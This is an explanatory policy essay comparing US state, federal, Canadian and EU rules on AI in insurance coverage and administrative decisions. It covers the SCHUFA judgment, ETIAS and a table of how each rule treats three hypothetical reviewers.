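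KFF explains that the Medicare Advantage rules date from 2023 and that CMS issued further guidance in 2024. The guidance allowed plans to use software that predicts how long a patient will need nursing care, but not to end coverage because of the prediction alone. That addresses part of what happened to Walter, the nursing home patient whose insurer stopped paying around the predicted date. However, a medical director who cites the prediction along with one line from Walter's chart might still comply with the guidance. CMS later proposed rules against bias in plans' AI, but did not finalise them.

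### Patients whom the state laws don't cover

RISE Health counts seven states that passed laws on insurers' AI in 2026 and six that did so before then. Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) includes Minnesota, which is not on that list, so the total is at least 14. In April, KFF had counted nine, according to Digital Health Insights. The totals also depend on which laws are counted. Illinois's 2026 law, for instance, concerns downcoding, in which an insurer pays a claim at a lower rate than the physician billed.

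Many patients in those 14 states don't benefit. Large employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. A federal law called ERISA exempts such plans from most state insurance rules, and KFF notes that most workers with employer coverage belong to one. As a result, California's SB 1120 can protect one patient but not another with the same insurer. ERISA itself requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Department of Labor has not explained what that means when software is involved.

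The newer federal efforts to override state AI laws have achieved less. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. A White House framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

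The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would limit some of the duties states can place on developers of very large models. It would leave in place rules for organisations that use AI, so it should not affect a law about how insurers review claims. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force, and that Democrats will control both chambers from January.

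Pressure can still change a law even if no one has overturned it. Colorado replaced its general AI law with a weaker one before any court had decided the challenges brought by xAI and the Justice Department. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* raises the possibility that states will drop their rules for insurers because they fear a similar fight.

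### Public decisions in Canada and at Europe's borders

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has a wider scope than the American insurance rules. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the directive covers any system that federal departments use to make or support an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. This includes tools that only sort applications. The department answers a weighted questionnaire, which places the system at one of four impact levels. At level 2 and above, outside experts must review the system, and the department must publish their review or a summary before launch. People who are denied a service or benefit must receive a meaningful explanation and a way to contest the decision.

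The directive requires a human to make the final decision only at levels 3 and 4. IRCC rates its visitor visa system "moderate", which is level 2, so the directive does not stop that system from refusing people. The ban on automatic refusals is IRCC's own policy, although a system that refused applicants would probably score higher on the questionnaire and might then need a human decision.

Peer review also happens too early to settle the dispute over indirect influence. The experts see the questionnaire, the design and the test results before officers have decided any of the applications that the software will leave to them.

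The European Union's rules for ETIAS, its travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, require some approvals to be automatic but forbid automatic refusals. Under the 2018 regulation, software compares each application with police and border databases and with risk indicators. If it finds no match, it must issue the authorisation automatically. If it finds one, staff check that the match is genuine, and then officials in the responsible country decide. Only those officials can refuse an applicant, and they may never do so automatically on the basis of a match with a risk indicator.

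Under the regulation, the officials who decide can see the match. When the match is to a stolen passport, they need to see it so they can check the record. A match to a risk indicator is more troubling because the indicator describes a group by characteristics such as age range, nationality and occupation. An official who sees such a match learns little about the individual but may still find it hard to ignore.

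### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as governments. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still request human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data must meet stricter conditions.

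Article 22 does not distinguish approvals from denials. An insurer that automatically agrees to pay for an operation has made a decision with legal effects, so it needs an exception for that too. Germany created one in Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act, which allows insurers to decide automatically when they grant the customer's request. Section 37 also lets them apply binding fee scales for medical treatment automatically, even if the customer receives less than requested, as long as the customer can then ask for a human to intervene.

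For years, a company that produced only scores could argue that Article 22 did not apply to it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument after a lender refused a woman a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but would not disclose how much each factor counted. It argued that the lender had made the decision and that it had only supplied information.

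The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2023, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The woman would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give, and SCHUFA could decline because it had made no decision.

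The judgment subjects such scores to Article 22, with its exceptions and safeguards, rather than making them illegal. It does not define how much reliance on a score counts as strong, but an organisation can no longer escape the rule simply by having a person issue the refusal. The reasoning applies particularly well to a vendor that scores requests for an insurer. If the insurer runs the model itself, there is no legal gap between two companies to close, and a court would more likely ask whether the insurer's reviewers contributed anything of their own.

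### Three reviewers who satisfy the same signature rule

Three clinicians at the invented insurer each deny a request for physical therapy. The first sees a recommendation to deny. The second sees only an AI summary of the file. The third sees the full file and no AI output, but receives only requests that the software would not approve. Courts have tested little of the relevant wording, so the table gives the most plausible readings.

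| Rule | Recommended denial shown | Only an AI summary shown | No output shown, deferred requests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Allowed if the reviewer also considers the patient's history and circumstances | Probably not enough | Allowed, but regulators can inspect the tool and its outcomes |
| Arizona | Allowed unless it is the sole basis for the denial | Unclear | Allowed |
| Utah | Allowed with independent judgment and disclosure of AI use | Unclear | Allowed with disclosure of AI use |
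| Medicare Advantage | Allowed if the decision reflects the patient's circumstances | Unclear | Allowed |
| Canada's directive | In scope; safeguards depend on impact level | In scope; safeguards depend on impact level | In scope; safeguards depend on impact level |
| Article 22 after SCHUFA | Restricted if the reviewer draws strongly on it | Restricted only if the summary largely settles the outcome | Probably not restricted |

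**The recommended denial** is the situation most legislators had in mind. Arizona's law forbids relying "solely" on a recommendation, and a director who glances at the file, finds one date that fits the recommendation and signs has not relied solely on it. The European test of drawing strongly on a score would probably still apply to that director.

Strong reliance on the software is hard to prove. If reviewers accept 98% of recommended denials, they may be deferring to the software, or the software may be right 98% of the time. A regulator could tell the difference by having clinicians decide a random sample of the same files without seeing the recommendation.

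Rules about recommendations can fail to protect patients from an incomplete summary. Suppose the summary omits the line on page nine showing that the patient did the required home exercises. Because the summary recommends nothing, a reviewer can judge the case independently and still wrongly deny the therapy. California's approach works better because it requires the reviewer to consider the patient's clinical history, and someone who has read only three paragraphs of software output has considered only the software's version of that history. But the bill does not expressly require anyone to open the original record. The proposal by Mello and colleagues to keep AI-curated summaries away from reviewers goes further than any rule in the table.

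A reviewer who doesn't see the AI's output can comply with every American rule in the table on every file. If a queue full of deferred requests makes reviewers stricter, the effect is visible only across many decisions, and these rules mostly govern individual decisions.

California's law comes closest to addressing this problem. It requires insurers to periodically review their tools' outcomes and ensure that the tools do not harm patients "directly or indirectly". The law also bans software that delays care, but this ban probably does not cover every deferral, even though some patients get an answer in minutes while deferred patients wait for days. If every deferral counted as an illegal delay, an insurer could not send hard cases to the clinicians whom the same law requires to decide them.

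Rules that count denials don't depend on what the reviewer saw. A 2026 Maryland law requires insurers to report adverse decisions every quarter and lets the state's insurance commissioner investigate a significant increase, according to RISE Health. But more wrongful denials at the invented insurer wouldn't trigger an investigation under this rule if total denials fell. If sorting doubled wrongful denials in the queue from 6 to 12 a day, reviewers would deny 102 requests a day, compared with 108 without the software.

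KFF reports that the Texas insurance commissioner can inspect an automated system for utilization review at any time. An inspector could ask for every past approval threshold and compare each change with the denials that followed. That comparison would have been a direct way to check the former employees' claims about EviCore's "dial".

### What physicians, insurers and regulators want

The American Medical Association adopted a policy at its 2026 annual meeting that opposes replacing physician review with autonomous or semiautonomous AI in coverage decisions. It also wants insurers to disclose how their tools work, what evidence they use and whether a qualified physician reviewed the decision, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. Disclosure is the best part of its case because, however accurate the software is, a physician who doesn't know why an insurer refused a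 treatment can't correct a mistake or supply missing records.

The opposition to using AI in place of physicians is harder to defend in full. Read literally, it also applies to automatic approvals, so patients would wait longer for treatments that nobody wants to refuse. Physicians also have a financial interest, since insurers' denials cost them income.

Insurers publicly object mostly to having to follow different rules in different states. AHIP wants a consistent national approach. Dan Jones of the Alliance of Community Health Plans, which represents some nonprofit insurers, told KFF Health News that dealing with a patchwork of laws takes time away from getting patients the right care.

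A more serious objection is that mandatory human review makes patients wait longer for decisions without improving them. Comments by Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, lend this some support, although he was criticising the laws for being too vague. Most of the state bills he has seen require a person to sign off on what AI proposes but don't define how much review is enough, and he expects people to get lazy and accept the computer's suggestions.

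Whether review is worth the wait depends on how many mistakes clinicians catch. Suppose the invented insurer's software proposes 100 denials a day, 4 of them wrong. At the earlier prices, reviewing them all costs 5,000 a day and a wrongful denial costs 20,000. The reviews pay for themselves if they prevent one wrongful denial every four days, or one in every 16 wrongful denials the software proposes. Clinicians who read the files could plausibly do that, even with some automation bias. Doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each claim probably could not, though their reviews would add little delay.

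The objection is therefore strong against a law that requires only a signature, but much weaker if the law specifies what the clinician must read. Letting software approve clear cases immediately also limits the delay. Insurers could strengthen their argument by publishing how often clinicians overturn proposed denials and how many days the reviews add.

State insurance regulators have mostly chosen to apply existing laws to AI. Their national association adopted a model bulletin in 2023, and at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it by April 2026, according to KFF. Insurers must follow existing insurance law when AI makes or supports a decision, and regulators can ask for their testing, validation and audit records. The strongest argument for this approach is that regulators who look at results don't have to decide whether PxDx is an algorithm or how long a review must take. But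 the approach depends on regulators asking for the records and having staff who can interpret them.

Federal regulators have been more reluctant. CMS left further AI safeguards out of its 2026 rule for Medicare Advantage, while its WISeR pilot brings AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare. The Trump administration argues that differing state rules hold back American companies competing with other countries. That is a reasonable argument for one national standard for insurers' AI, but if the federal government removes the state rules before setting that standard, there will be none. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told KFF Health News that the real question for now is "should it be state or not at all?"
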